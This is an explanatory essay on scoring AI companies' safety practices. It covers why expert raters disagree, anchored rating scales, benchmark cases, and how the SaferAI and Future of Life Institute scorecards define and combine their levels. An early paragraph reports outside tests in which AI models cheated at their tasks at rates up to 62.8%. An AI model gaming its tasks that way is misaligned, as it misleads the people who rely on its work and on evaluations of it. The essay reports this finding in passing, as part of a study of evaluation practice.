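# Scoring AI developers' safety practices: rating scales with written levels, and calibrating experts on a benchmark case

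## Why can two experts who agree about an AI company give it different scores?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments have begun to regulate them, but the companies still largely decide how to test a system before release, who can stop a release, and what the public learns about either. Since 2023, several groups outside the industry have tried to score how well the companies do this. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, seven experts gave nine companies letter grades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, gave twelve companies percentages. A rater is a person who assigns such scores, a subject is the company or company document being scored,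 and a criterion is an aspect of the subject that gets its own score.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons to grade AI companies' safety policies. Grading can reveal weaknesses that a company then fixes, and a public grade gives a company that wants to look responsible a reason to improve. Regulators may one day have to make such judgements and could learn from the practice. Most of the public lacks the expertise to judge technical policies alone, and the paper adds that companies should not "grade their own homework". For grading to serve these purposes, scores must be comparable, so that a 6 for one company means better safety practices than a 5 for another, even when different people gave the scores.

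Experts have to judge a company's safety practices because no instrument measures them. Outsiders can measure how a model behaves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes public tests by the startup Gray Swan in which models cheated at their tasks at rates from 0.8% to 62.8%. A company's behaviour is harder to see. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) and has to assume that official reports are truthful. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), its reviewers based their judgements largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

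### What raters score

Much of the scoring concerns safety frameworks, the policies that companies publish for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their systems. A rater might check whether a framework states the maximum harm the company would accept, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. For model testing, a rater might check whether independent experts could examine a model before its release. On internal governance, the Future of Life Institute reports that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives. Raters also score whistleblower protection, where the institute found that Meta's written policy looks reasonable but that Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

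In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers score companies only on what they publish about their models, such as what data the models were trained on. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), but the researchers also changed their criteria, which may explain some of the drop.

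### Facts, standards and the use of the scale

Two raters may give a company different scores because they believe different things about it. Stelling and colleagues point out, for example, that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. A rater who has read only the framework will give xAI credit for the promise, while one who remembers the release probably won't. Giving both raters the same file should resolve most of this factual disagreement.

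Raters can also have all the same facts and still disagree about how much is enough. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used five-point scales with a written description of each level, and had first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing where their scores differed. Each saw the complete answers, so none of them lacked information about what they were rating. One criterion was whether the answer made the limits of an AI clear. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4 on this criterion, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those answers a 2.

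Interviews showed that C and A gave different scores because they had different standards for an adequate answer. C reserved high marks for answers that told users outright that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and pointed towards professional help. More evidence about the answers would not have changed either expert's mind.

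The remaining reason is that people who agree on the facts and on what is adequate may still use the scale differently, turning the same opinion into different numbers. The best-known evidence comes from studies of jury awards. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), people eligible for jury service judged personal injury cases. They largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their answers were much more erratic when they had to state the punishment in dollars. Sunstein later attributed this to "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference case with a number already attached, which people can compare other cases against, and the participants had none.

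The jury result probably overstates how widely a panel of AI experts' scores would vary, though, because dollar awards have no upper limit and a score out of 10 does. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) found in a related experiment that judgements were fairly uniform on a scale from 0 to 6. But a closed scale only helps people who have roughly the same idea of what its ends mean, and it is far from obvious what a 10 looks like for an AI company.

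### One opinion, two scores

Suppose two panellists, Weber and Adeyemi, study the same company. It publishes a safety framework, tests for dangerous capabilities and lets one outside group examine its models before release. It has no executive in charge of risk and no internal audit. Both panellists think it does about 30% of what the operator of a nuclear plant would do in its place, and that the best company in the AI industry manages about 50%. Both would refuse to let it release a much stronger system under its present safeguards. (Nobody carries such tidy percentages around in their head; they are here to make the arithmetic visible.)

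Now each expert has to give the company a score from 0 to 10. If *q* is the quality they see in the company and *T* is the quality they think deserves a 10, the score is 10 × *q*/*T*. Both put *q* at 30. To Adeyemi a 10 means "as safe as a nuclear operator", so *T* is 100 and she writes 3. To Weber a 10 means "best in the industry", so *T* is 50 and he writes 6. They agree about the company, but anyone reading the scorecard would think they seriously disagreed. The average of their scores, 4.5, doesn't represent their shared view on either scale.

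Real figures give a gap of about this size. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on criteria taken from the practice of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's framework (the version of May 2025) scored highest, at 34%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score of an imaginary company that matches the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Out of 10, Anthropic's framework earns 3.4 against the full criteria, 6.7 against the peer ceiling, and 10 if the top score is defined as the best existing framework.

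Asking both raters what the company would have to change before they would accept a release can show which kind of disagreement they have. Weber and Adeyemi will give the same list, whereas the psychiatrists would not. Comparing rankings also helps. Weber's scores are double Adeyemi's for every company, so both put the companies in the same order. If two raters order the companies differently, the cause has to be something other than how they use the numbers. SaferAI places Meta a point above Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), while AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, has Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to what each scorecard covers, since they scored only the commitments in the frameworks and others also counted research and model cards.

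### Errors that raters make

Psychologists who study ratings have named several habits that distort scores, including *severity*, a rater's tendency to score all subjects lower than other raters do, and *leniency*, the opposite. In the experiment by Jafari and colleagues, A averaged 4.19 out of 5 and C averaged 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. Adeyemi would also look severe in a table of results, although her opinion of the company is exactly the same as Weber's, so the cause can't be identified from the pattern of scores alone.

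Other raters crowd their scores in the middle of the scale and avoid both ends. The wording of a scale can encourage this, because a rater who can't distinguish the middle levels has little reason to leave them. Alaga and colleagues warn that the middle tiers of their six-grade rubric may be hard to tell apart. A C means that a framework shows effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes", while a D means that the effort is not commensurate.

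A *halo* is an overall impression that affects scores on criteria that should be judged separately. For example, a company with an admired research team might also get good marks for its whistleblowing policy. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's work of 1920 and treats very high consistency across unrelated criteria as a symptom. Among the three psychiatrists, B's scores for empathy and for clarity about the AI's limits had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), against 0.40 for A's. A correlation that high is a reason to suspect a halo, but it doesn't prove one, because a well-run company may really be good at many things.

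*Restricted range* means that a rater uses only a small part of the scale. C gave a 2 for clarity about limits to 332 of the 360 answers, so those scores barely distinguish good answers from bad ones. Scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything, so C's correlation of only 0.05 between the same two criteria doesn't show that C avoided the halo effect. Scores can also cluster because the companies are similar, which may well be why eight of SaferAI's twelve companies scored 20% or less.

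### What kind of number a score is

On an *ordered* scale, a higher score means only that something is better, not how much better. On a scale with *equal steps*, the distance from 2 to 3 is also the same difference in quality as the distance from 7 to 8. Letter grades are ordered, but converting them into numbers and averaging them, as the Future of Life Institute does, assumes equal steps. With four points for an A, two for a C and none for an F, a company with one A and one F averages 2.0, and so does a company with two Cs. Giving both companies the same score implies that they are equally safe, which is a judgment about AI risk that doesn't follow from the order of the grades.

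Alaga and colleagues give an example where a simple average of the grades seems misleading. Their rubric has seven criteria, including credibility (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it) and robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty). They write that a framework with an F on both of these and an A on the other five would not be praiseworthy. If an A is worth four points and an F zero, that framework would average 2.86, which is higher than Anthropic's leading score of 2.66 in the 2026 index.

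Weber and Adeyemi also used different kinds of standard. An *absolute* standard compares a company with a fixed requirement, and a *relative* standard compares it with other companies. The choice matters most when the whole industry changes. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approach certain danger thresholds. A rater with an absolute standard marks all four down, while a rater who only compares them with one another may see hardly any change. An advantage of relative standards is that whatever the best company already does is clearly feasible, whereas a standard taken from nuclear power is open to the objection that AI is a much younger industry. Stelling and colleagues grant that their low scores "may be natural" for that reason.

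*Reliability* is the degree to which scores would be the same with other raters or on another occasion. Statisticians have several measures of agreement for it. *Validity* is the degree to which scores measure what their makers claim they measure.

Scorers can agree on a score that is weak evidence of what it is meant to measure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split eight pledges that companies made from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no questions, partly to leave scorers less room for subjective judgement. A company got a 1 if the researchers found public documents from the company showing that it had kept that part of a pledge, and otherwise a 0. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored 0%. Two careful people could easily agree on those zeros. But as the researchers acknowledge, a company with excellent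 security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security, so the score is much better evidence about disclosure than about security.

### What written levels and benchmark cases can fix

One of two common remedies for scores that mean different things to different raters is the *level description*, a text that states what a subject must show to earn a given score. A scale whose levels have these descriptions is called an *anchored scale*. The descriptions are meant to fix what each number means. If the form had defined a 10 as "meets the requirements for a nuclear operator", Weber would also have written 3. A precise description can also set the standard of adequacy for the exercise, even if raters privately hold different standards, though the psychiatrists had level descriptions and still disagreed.

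A *benchmark case* is a description of a real or invented company. All raters either score it or learn its score, so that they use the scale in the same way. It does for a panel what a modulus would have done for the jurors. Suppose Weber gives the company a 6 and Adeyemi gives it a 3. Both have read the same facts, so the organisers know before the real scoring starts that the two either use the scale differently or hold different standards. They can then discuss the difference with the raters before the real scoring or adjust the scores afterwards.

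Even perfect level descriptions and a well-chosen benchmark case can't make up for missing evidence. If a company doesn't disclose who has access to its model weights, the panel can't tell. Finding out takes someone inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors work within AI companies and that their remit include the protection of model weights.

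## How does a written description of each level fix what a score means?

In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced the best-known method for writing level descriptions, so that head nurses could rate other nurses by a common standard. Many employers used graphic scales, which are lines running from, say, "poor" to "excellent" for a quality such as leadership. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a research review on rating employees, reports that decades of studies found ratings on such scales unreliable, too generous and bunched together. Many scholars attributed these problems to the form's lack of guidance. Smith and Kendall put short examples of behaviour beside the points on the line, so that a rater could compare the nurse with the examples. Psychologists call the result a *behaviourally anchored rating scale*.

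### From incidents to a scale

The method starts by asking people who know the job well to describe occasions when someone did it strikingly well or badly, including the circumstances. It takes many such incidents. The National Research Council mentions work on military officers that gathered more than 3,000. For AI companies, the informants might be outside testers, former employees and journalists. One might report that a company gave an outside group two weeks with a model before release and let it publish everything it found.

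The researchers then sort the incidents into criteria and define each one. Outside testing could be one criterion and public disclosure another.

Smith and Kendall called the next step *retranslation*. A second group of experts receives the definitions and the incidents in random order, without seeing how the first group sorted them, and each expert assigns every incident to a criterion. This resembles checking a translation by having a second translator turn it back into the original language. The researchers keep an incident only if enough of the second group assign it to its original criterion, and the threshold is often between 50% and 75%. For example, if six out of ten experts assign the incident "the company's own staff wrote the public summary of the outside group's findings" to its original criterion, outside testing, and four assign it to disclosure, it passes a 50% threshold but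 fails a 75% one.

Finally, experts rate how good or bad the behaviour in each remaining incident is. The average rating sets the incident's place on the scale, but the incident is used only if the ratings are close enough together. Suppose eight experts rate the two weeks of testing with freedom to publish on a scale from 0 to 4. Six of them give it a 3, one gives it a 2 and one gives it a 4. The average is 3 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically lie from their average, is about 0.5, so the incident can serve as an example of a 3.

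Now suppose a government institute tested a model with full access before release. Four experts care mostly about the access and give 4, 4, 3 and 3. The other four doubt that the institute is independent and give 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 2, a score that none of the eight gave. The standard deviation is about 1.7, and researchers commonly drop incidents above 1.5. (That limit is usual for scales of five to nine points. With only five, a stricter one would make sense.)

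The remaining examples are ones that experts understand in the same way. In a field as unsettled as AI safety, this excludes cases like the incident with the government institute, which experts disagree about, so the finished scale doesn't help raters with the cases where they most need it. The method would also be hard to apply in practice, because a dozen companies don't produce 3,000 incidents and the second group of experts would probably come from the same small circle as the first.

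### A five-level scale for outside testing

A panel can also skip the incidents and write each level as a set of requirements. A scale for outside testing before release might look like this:

| Level | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | No outside testing |
| 1 | Outside testing, but only after release |
| 2 | Outside testing before release, with limited access and a summary written by the company |
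| 3 | As level 2, but with deep access and freedom for the testers to publish |
| 4 | As level 3, plus a rule that binds the release decision to the result |

With this scale, Weber and Adeyemi, who gave the same company a 6 and a 3, would look for the same things. If the outside group that examines the company's models before release gets limited access, and the company writes the summary, both have to give the company a 2 on this criterion, whatever they privately think a good company would do.

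The wording still leaves room for interpretation when it is applied to real companies. In one edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about outside testing of models from 2025. Outside groups finished testing OpenAI's GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company. GPT-5 reaches at least level 2 if "release" means release to the public, but it could fall to level 1 if broad internal deployment counts. At level 1, it would rank below the models of xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which both told the institute that their outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment.

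"Deep access" is also unclear. OpenAI gave at least one tester a version of GPT-5 without safety filters or the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. Google DeepMind switched off only the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gave one tester more than three weeks. Which company the definition favours therefore depends on whether it requires a version without refusal training or more than three weeks of access. The panel could borrow from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which mentions access to a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.

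Specific descriptions leave less room for interpretation, but raters can read them too literally. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) note in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* that raters tend to mistake the examples on an anchored scale for requirements, when each example is only one of many behaviours that would deserve the score. A rater might, for instance, refuse a 3 to a company because its testers had a different kind of access from the one described, even if that access was better.

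Examples can also distort the score. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, people watched lectures and rated them on scales whose examples weren't representative of the lecturer's overall performance. The ratings moved towards the examples. Half of the raters read the scale before the lectures and half afterwards, and the order made no difference, which suggests that the examples affected what people remembered and probably not what they noticed. Something similar could happen when rating GPT-5. The testing nonprofit METR published its full report on the model, but outside groups generally needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release. If level 3 gave "an outside group published its full report" as its example, a rater might recognise METR's report and forget the restriction.

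A reasonable compromise is to state the principle first and then give a few different examples, labeled as examples. For level 3, the principle might be that testers can look for dangerous abilities without safety measures getting in the way, and that the company can't suppress what they find.

Five levels are probably enough. According to the National Research Council, the psychologists Frank Landy and James Farr concluded in a 1980 review that ratings don't become more reliable with more than five categories, and become less reliable with fewer than three or more than nine. A scale from 0 to 10 would also need eleven descriptions, and it's hard to think of eleven kinds of outside testing that a rater could tell apart. Describing only some of the levels saves work but may let in more bias. Reilly and colleagues (2006) found that ratings of job interviews were less prone to bias against disabled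 applicants when all five points had a description than when only the two ends did.

### Companies that fall between levels

Some companies don't fit any level. Developers such as DeepSeek and Meta have published model weights, which lets anyone examine a model in depth and write about it after release. A company that did this but allowed no outside testing before release would offer the deep access and freedom to publish described in level 3, but it wouldn't meet level 2, which requires that testing.

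Under a strict rule, a company gets the highest level for which it meets that level's requirements and all those below it, so this one gets a 1. If the instructions only ask for the level that fits best, one rater will choose 1 because of the timing and another will choose 3 because of the access, and they will disagree as Weber and Adeyemi did at first. A third rule gives one point for each of four requirements: testing before release, deep access, freedom to publish and a binding rule. The company then gets 2 out of 4, but so does a company that gives testers deep access before release and insists on approving what they publish.

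Adding up points treats the two companies as equally good, which seems wrong for this criterion. Tests after release can't keep a dangerous model from the public, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. The strict rule reflects this, but it gives a company at level 2 no credit for deep access until the company also gives its testers freedom to publish. Half levels would soften this, but they turn five possible scores into nine, the most that Landy and Farr's finding supports.

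Whichever rule the panel chooses, someone other than the raters can do the arithmetic. In 1972 Blanz and Ghiselli proposed a "mixed standard scale", which the National Research Council also describes. Raters see examples of good, average and poor performance in random order, and say whether the person they are rating is better than, worse than or about the same as each example. Somebody else works out the score. A panel rating AI developers could similarly have its experts record only which requirements a company meets. The organisers would then apply the rule, and could later try a different one without asking the experts to score everything again.

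### When a company says nothing

The Future of Life Institute entered only "Not Mentioned" under outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. That could mean no outside testing took place, or that it did and the company did not disclose it.

The industry average depends on how the panel treats the three silent companies. If level 3 is read strictly, to require that testers can publish without the company's approval, the institute's information puts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI at level 2 and Z.ai at level 3. The average for all eight companies is about 1.4 if the silent three get a 0, and 2.2 if the panel leaves them out. If the panel instead accepts that each of the three could be anywhere from 0 to 4, the average is between 1.4 and 2.9.

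If silent companies are left out, a company with poor practices does better by disclosing nothing. Counting silence as a 0 avoids that, but the score then partly measures disclosure, as it did for the White House pledges. The best rule probably depends on the criterion. A company that paid for outside tests before release has a strong reason to mention them, so silence about them is fairly good evidence that there were none. Silence about the security of model weights is weaker evidence of poor practice, because a careful company might keep its defences secret to avoid helping attackers.

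Z.ai's place at the top suggests that the level descriptions should also cover who the testers are and what counts as proof. The company reported giving its testers a model without refusal training, unlimited queries and the right to publish without approval after release. But the only source for this is Z.ai's own answers to the institute's survey, and the one tester it named belongs to a Chinese government ministry. Many panellists would hesitate to rank Z.ai above Anthropic on that basis. A panel could address the question of proof by publishing a note on the strength of the evidence beside each score. Accounting for who the testers are would require adding a requirement to the scale itself.

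### Do level descriptions improve ratings?

Psychologists began comparing anchored scales with simpler ones soon after Smith and Kendall's paper, and some early results were mildly encouraging. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on three kinds of scale. The first had examples of behaviour, the second had the same criteria and definitions without the examples, and the third listed personal traits. The first scale did "somewhat" better than the other two on three of four measures of quality. Its comparison with the second is the informative one because those two scales differed only in the examples.

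Later reviews were discouraging. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) concluded that the method's strength may lie mainly in the criteria it produces, rather than in marking the scale with examples instead of bare numbers. Landy later recalled that he and Farr had considered hundreds of articles from three decades. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* recounts that Landy and Farr found no unequivocal evidence for any one format and called for a moratorium on research into formats. Jacobs, Kafry and Zedeck reached a similar view the same year. In 1991 the National Research Council reported a consensus among several reviews that a scale's format has very little effect on the quality of ratings, provided that the form makes clear what each criterion and level means.

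That condition matters a great deal for AI scorecards. The reviews found that carefully defined scales work about equally well, which doesn't show that a vague scale would work as well. Kingstrom and Bass (1981) pointed out that in several studies the researchers had used Smith and Kendall's method to produce the criteria for all the scales they compared. The simpler scales therefore shared much of the method's benefit, and the studies compared ways of presenting the same content.

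In a 1973 study, the superiors of 537 department store managers rated them on an anchored scale and also rated how often they showed each example of behaviour. The anchored scale ratings showed less halo and leniency. The two sets of ratings largely agreed, but this was to be expected because both methods used the same criteria, which the raters had helped to develop.

*Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems* notes that many of the comparisons involved students and teachers, and that only a few sound comparisons had managers rating their staff.

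A more serious objection is that most of this research judged scales by the wrong measure. Researchers counted a scale as better if it produced less halo, less leniency or a wider spread of scores. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that studies didn't define or calculate these "errors" consistently. High scores on every criterion may also be deserved, in which case a scale that spread them out would make the ratings less accurate. Hoffman and colleagues report that the link between such errors and accuracy is weak, and that ratings with more of them are sometimes more accurate. For this reason, they call the conclusions of the older literature "dubious".

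They also ran two studies. In the first, bosses and subordinates rated managers who were starting a business degree. The raters used an ordinary form for 131 managers. For 190 managers in later years, they used a form with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour for each criterion. Ratings on the new form distinguished better between criteria and contained less random error. The definitions and examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the two forms went to different people in different years and the researchers changed other parts of the form at the same time. The second study, in a laboratory, compared ratings with experts' scores. People who used the new form were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as people who had gone through rater training. These results support giving raters definitions and examples, though the form didn't tie its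 examples to particular scores as the levels for outside testing do.

The most favourable results come from job interviews. Taylor and Small (2002) combined studies of interviews in which applicants describe what they did in past situations. Interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.35 with later job performance when they had written descriptions of each level, and at 0.26 when they did not. Agreement between interviewers was only slightly higher with the descriptions, at 0.77 compared with 0.73. The ratings with and without descriptions came mostly from different studies with different interviewers, so the descriptions may not explain all of the difference. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, also associate anchored scales in interviews with better predictions and less bias.

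Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics, the tables of criteria and levels that teachers use to mark essays and projects. They concluded that rubrics can make marking more consistent, especially if markers score each criterion separately, the wording fits the task, and the markers also have sample answers or training. They didn't find that a rubric by itself makes the marks more valid.

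Studies of interviews and essays are probably a better guide to AI panels than the older studies of employees. A supervisor who fills in a yearly appraisal relies on memory, and the National Research Council cites research suggesting that supervisors remember general impressions, such as "mature" or "hard-working", and reconstruct the behaviour from those. Wording on the form cannot restore what they have forgotten. An interviewer or teacher can compare the answer directly with the description, much as a panellist can with a company's safety framework. Level descriptions therefore seem likely to make an AI panel more consistent, but some disagreement would probably remain, as it did among the three psychiatrists, who also had the full text and written levels.

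Even with written levels, a higher score may not mean a safer company. During the Second World War, American military psychologists selected bombardiers with a test that predicted success in training well, but a later study found no correlation between the scores and hitting the target. Similarly, a company could rise from level 1 to level 3 on outside testing without its models becoming less dangerous, for instance if the testers look for the wrong things.

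Most of the research concerns jobs below managerial level, but managing the risks of AI is more like a manager's job than a simple routine one. The National Research Council warns that detailed lists of tasks and standards are unlikely to capture how well managers perform, and may draw raters' attention to trivial things. On a scale for outside testing, raters might focus too much on the number of weeks of access because it's easy to check.

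### The case for building the scale anyway

Defenders of anchored scales reply that the main benefit comes from building them. Schwab and colleagues' conclusion lends some support to this view, since the criteria come out of that work. The store managers in the 1973 study found the process extremely time-consuming, but felt it gave them a better understanding of which behaviour mattered in their jobs. If a panel argues out whether internal use counts as release before it scores, that disagreement won't turn up unexplained in the scores.

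The other argument for written levels is that they give better feedback. A company at level 2 can read what level 3 requires, while a company that gets a C learns only that the panel was unimpressed. The National Research Council adds that people often respond to criticism by denying that it is valid, especially when the standard isn't concrete. A low grade is easier to dismiss than a statement like "you don't let testers publish without your approval." There is evidence that specific feedback improves performance, but some of it is weak. One study the council cites found a correlation of 0.52 between how specific feedback was and how productive workers were, but it covered only 18 people who ground metal objects and didn't compare anchored scales with other forms.

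Neither argument shows that Smith and Kendall's full procedure is worth the effort. The council found "no compelling evidence" that behaviour-based scales do better than other scales developed with the same care. A small panel may get most of the benefit with much less work by drafting levels together and trying them on a few real companies. But experts who receive a finished scale miss the discussion that produced it, and so do the companies. Inviting company staff to help write the levels would involve the people who could act on them, but they might argue for levels their employers already meet.

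## How do the published scorecards of AI companies define their levels?

Of the groups that publish scores for AI companies, SaferAI comes closest to describing every level in words. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria, using seven percentages that each have a written description. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers for letter grades, and two groups of researchers ask only yes-or-no questions.

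### SaferAI's seven levels

In shortened form, the levels are:

| Score | What a framework shows on the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of it |
| 10% | A minimal reference, with almost no detail about how the company would do it |
| 25% | Signs that the company has started to think about it, but sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach and partial implementation, with important gaps |
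| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including attention to unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The levels are closer together at the ends than in the middle because, the authors argue, telling "absent" from "barely there" takes more precision than telling two middling efforts apart. The extra precision is useful at the bottom, where most of the companies are. Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. By the level descriptions, a typical framework is somewhere between a minimal reference and first thoughts, although an average can hide differences between categories. Anthropic, for example, has 49% for risk governance and 21% for risk analysis.

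Many of the individual scores are zero or close to it. No company scores above 10% for having a way to discover kinds of risk not yet identified. Seven of the twelve get 0% for internal audit, and the median for having an executive in charge of risk is also 0%. These are probably the most reliable scores in the paper, because a rater only has to check that the framework contains nothing on the subject.

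The higher levels of the scale depend more on the rater's judgment. SaferAI uses the same seven descriptions for all 65 criteria, so they can't include specifics such as how long an outside test must last. Those are in a separate checklist for each criterion. Under the checklist for risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, the company should state a clear limit in each area, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario.

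Suppose a framework gives a specific number of deaths for biological weapons but says only that cyber risks must stay "acceptable". One rater might call the criterion "partially addressed" (25%) and another "moderately addressed" (50%). Both ratings would fit the scale, because its descriptions don't say how much of the checklist a company has to meet for each level. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between these two levels isn't always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. The five-level scale for outside testing in the previous section leaves less room for disagreement because it lists the requirements at each level. But SaferAI would have needed 455 such descriptions, seven for each criterion, so it's understandable that it used seven in total and a set of checklists.

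The upper levels have a different problem, because they depend on how well a company implements its measures, which SaferAI's raters can't see. To earn 75%, a company's implementation must appear thorough, but the raters read only the framework, which is a set of promises. Stelling and colleagues write that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could do well on the criterion for danger thresholds even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model. Readers can easily miss this. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news story about an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, described a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion.

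SaferAI's raters look at how firmly a company commits itself, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". SaferAI makes some exceptions where a company can reach the same goal in two ways. For instance, a company that doesn't test its models thoroughly itself can get full marks by having outsiders do it.

### From 65 scores to one

SaferAI combines the scores by weighting each criterion according to how important its researchers think it is. The weights are nested. An indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which numbers the criteria the same way, gives the weights for risk identification. Risk identification makes up 25% of the overall score. Classifying known risks makes up 40% of that dimension, and covering the risks described in the literature makes up 50% of the classification score. Coverage of the literature therefore makes up 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5% of the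 overall score.

If a rater moves a company from 25% to 50% on this criterion alone, its overall score rises by 1.25 points. That is slightly more than the distance between Anthropic and OpenAI. (The weights in the sheet are from July 2025, but SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed so that scores stay comparable over time.)

One researcher gave the first scores for three of the four dimensions, and a second did so for the fourth, risk governance. Two more then checked that all the scores were well reasoned and consistent between companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This should catch most slips, but it isn't the same as having several people score independently, because the checkers started from the first researchers' scores.

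The division of labour also makes dimensions harder to compare. Combining the best governance provisions in the industry would earn 75%, while combining the best provisions on risk analysis would earn 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries but have to invent much of the risk analysis. That is plausible, but the researcher who scored governance may just have been more lenient than the one who scored the rest. Comparisons between companies are more reliable, because the same person gave all twelve their first score on each criterion.

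SaferAI's greatest strength is that it publishes its reasons. Each score comes with quotations from the company's framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, totaling more than 100,000 words, or roughly 130 per score. A company that thinks it deserved 50% for risk tolerance can look up the passage SaferAI relied on and point to one that SaferAI overlooked. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

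The scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. Individual scores can also change a lot. Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% in the 2025 sheet to 23% in the later paper, while xAI's rose from 5% to 22%. xAI released the final version of its framework in August 2025, which may explain the increase.

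Comparisons with SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, are even riskier because those ratings also counted research papers and system cards, which are documents that companies publish about particular models. SaferAI stopped counting these documents partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. It was also unclear how to treat old research. If, in 2022, a company described a method of searching for unknown risks, but its current framework doesn't mention that method, the company may have stopped using it.

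### Letter grades in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers much more than safety frameworks. Its Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, with subjects ranging from bug bounties to military contracts. Future of Life Institute staff collect the evidence from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Outside reviewers, most of them professors, then read the evidence and assign the grades.

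The reviewers give each company a single letter grade for a whole domain, rather than one for each indicator, and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. Risk assessment, for example, has six indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, and trials of how much a model helps people cause harm. One reviewer might think the trials matter most and give every company a poor grade, because none had run them for the models in question. Another might treat the lack of trials as one gap among several.

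Nobody outside the institute can tell whether this happened, because the individual grades are confidential. A domain average of C could come from four Cs or from two As and two Fs. Confidentiality may help academics be frank about companies whose models or funding they rely on, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping their grading consistent.

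The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains, so each domain makes up a sixth of the total. A company can therefore make up for poor planning with openness. Anthropic's best grade is a B+ for information sharing, and its worst is a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Raising the first grade by a third of a letter would offset lowering the second by the same amount. Some readers would accept that trade, but many of the people who worry most about AI would not.

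It is harder to establish what a B requires. The institute says the reviewers' grading sheets contained scales with absolute standards, but it doesn't quote those scales in its account of its method. It says reviewers also received a summary of relevant rules, including the EU's code of practice and California's law on advanced AI, as background rather than as an official rubric.

The published comments suggest that reviewers sometimes followed different rules. On whistleblowing, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A written rule for grading silent companies would have settled this before the grading.

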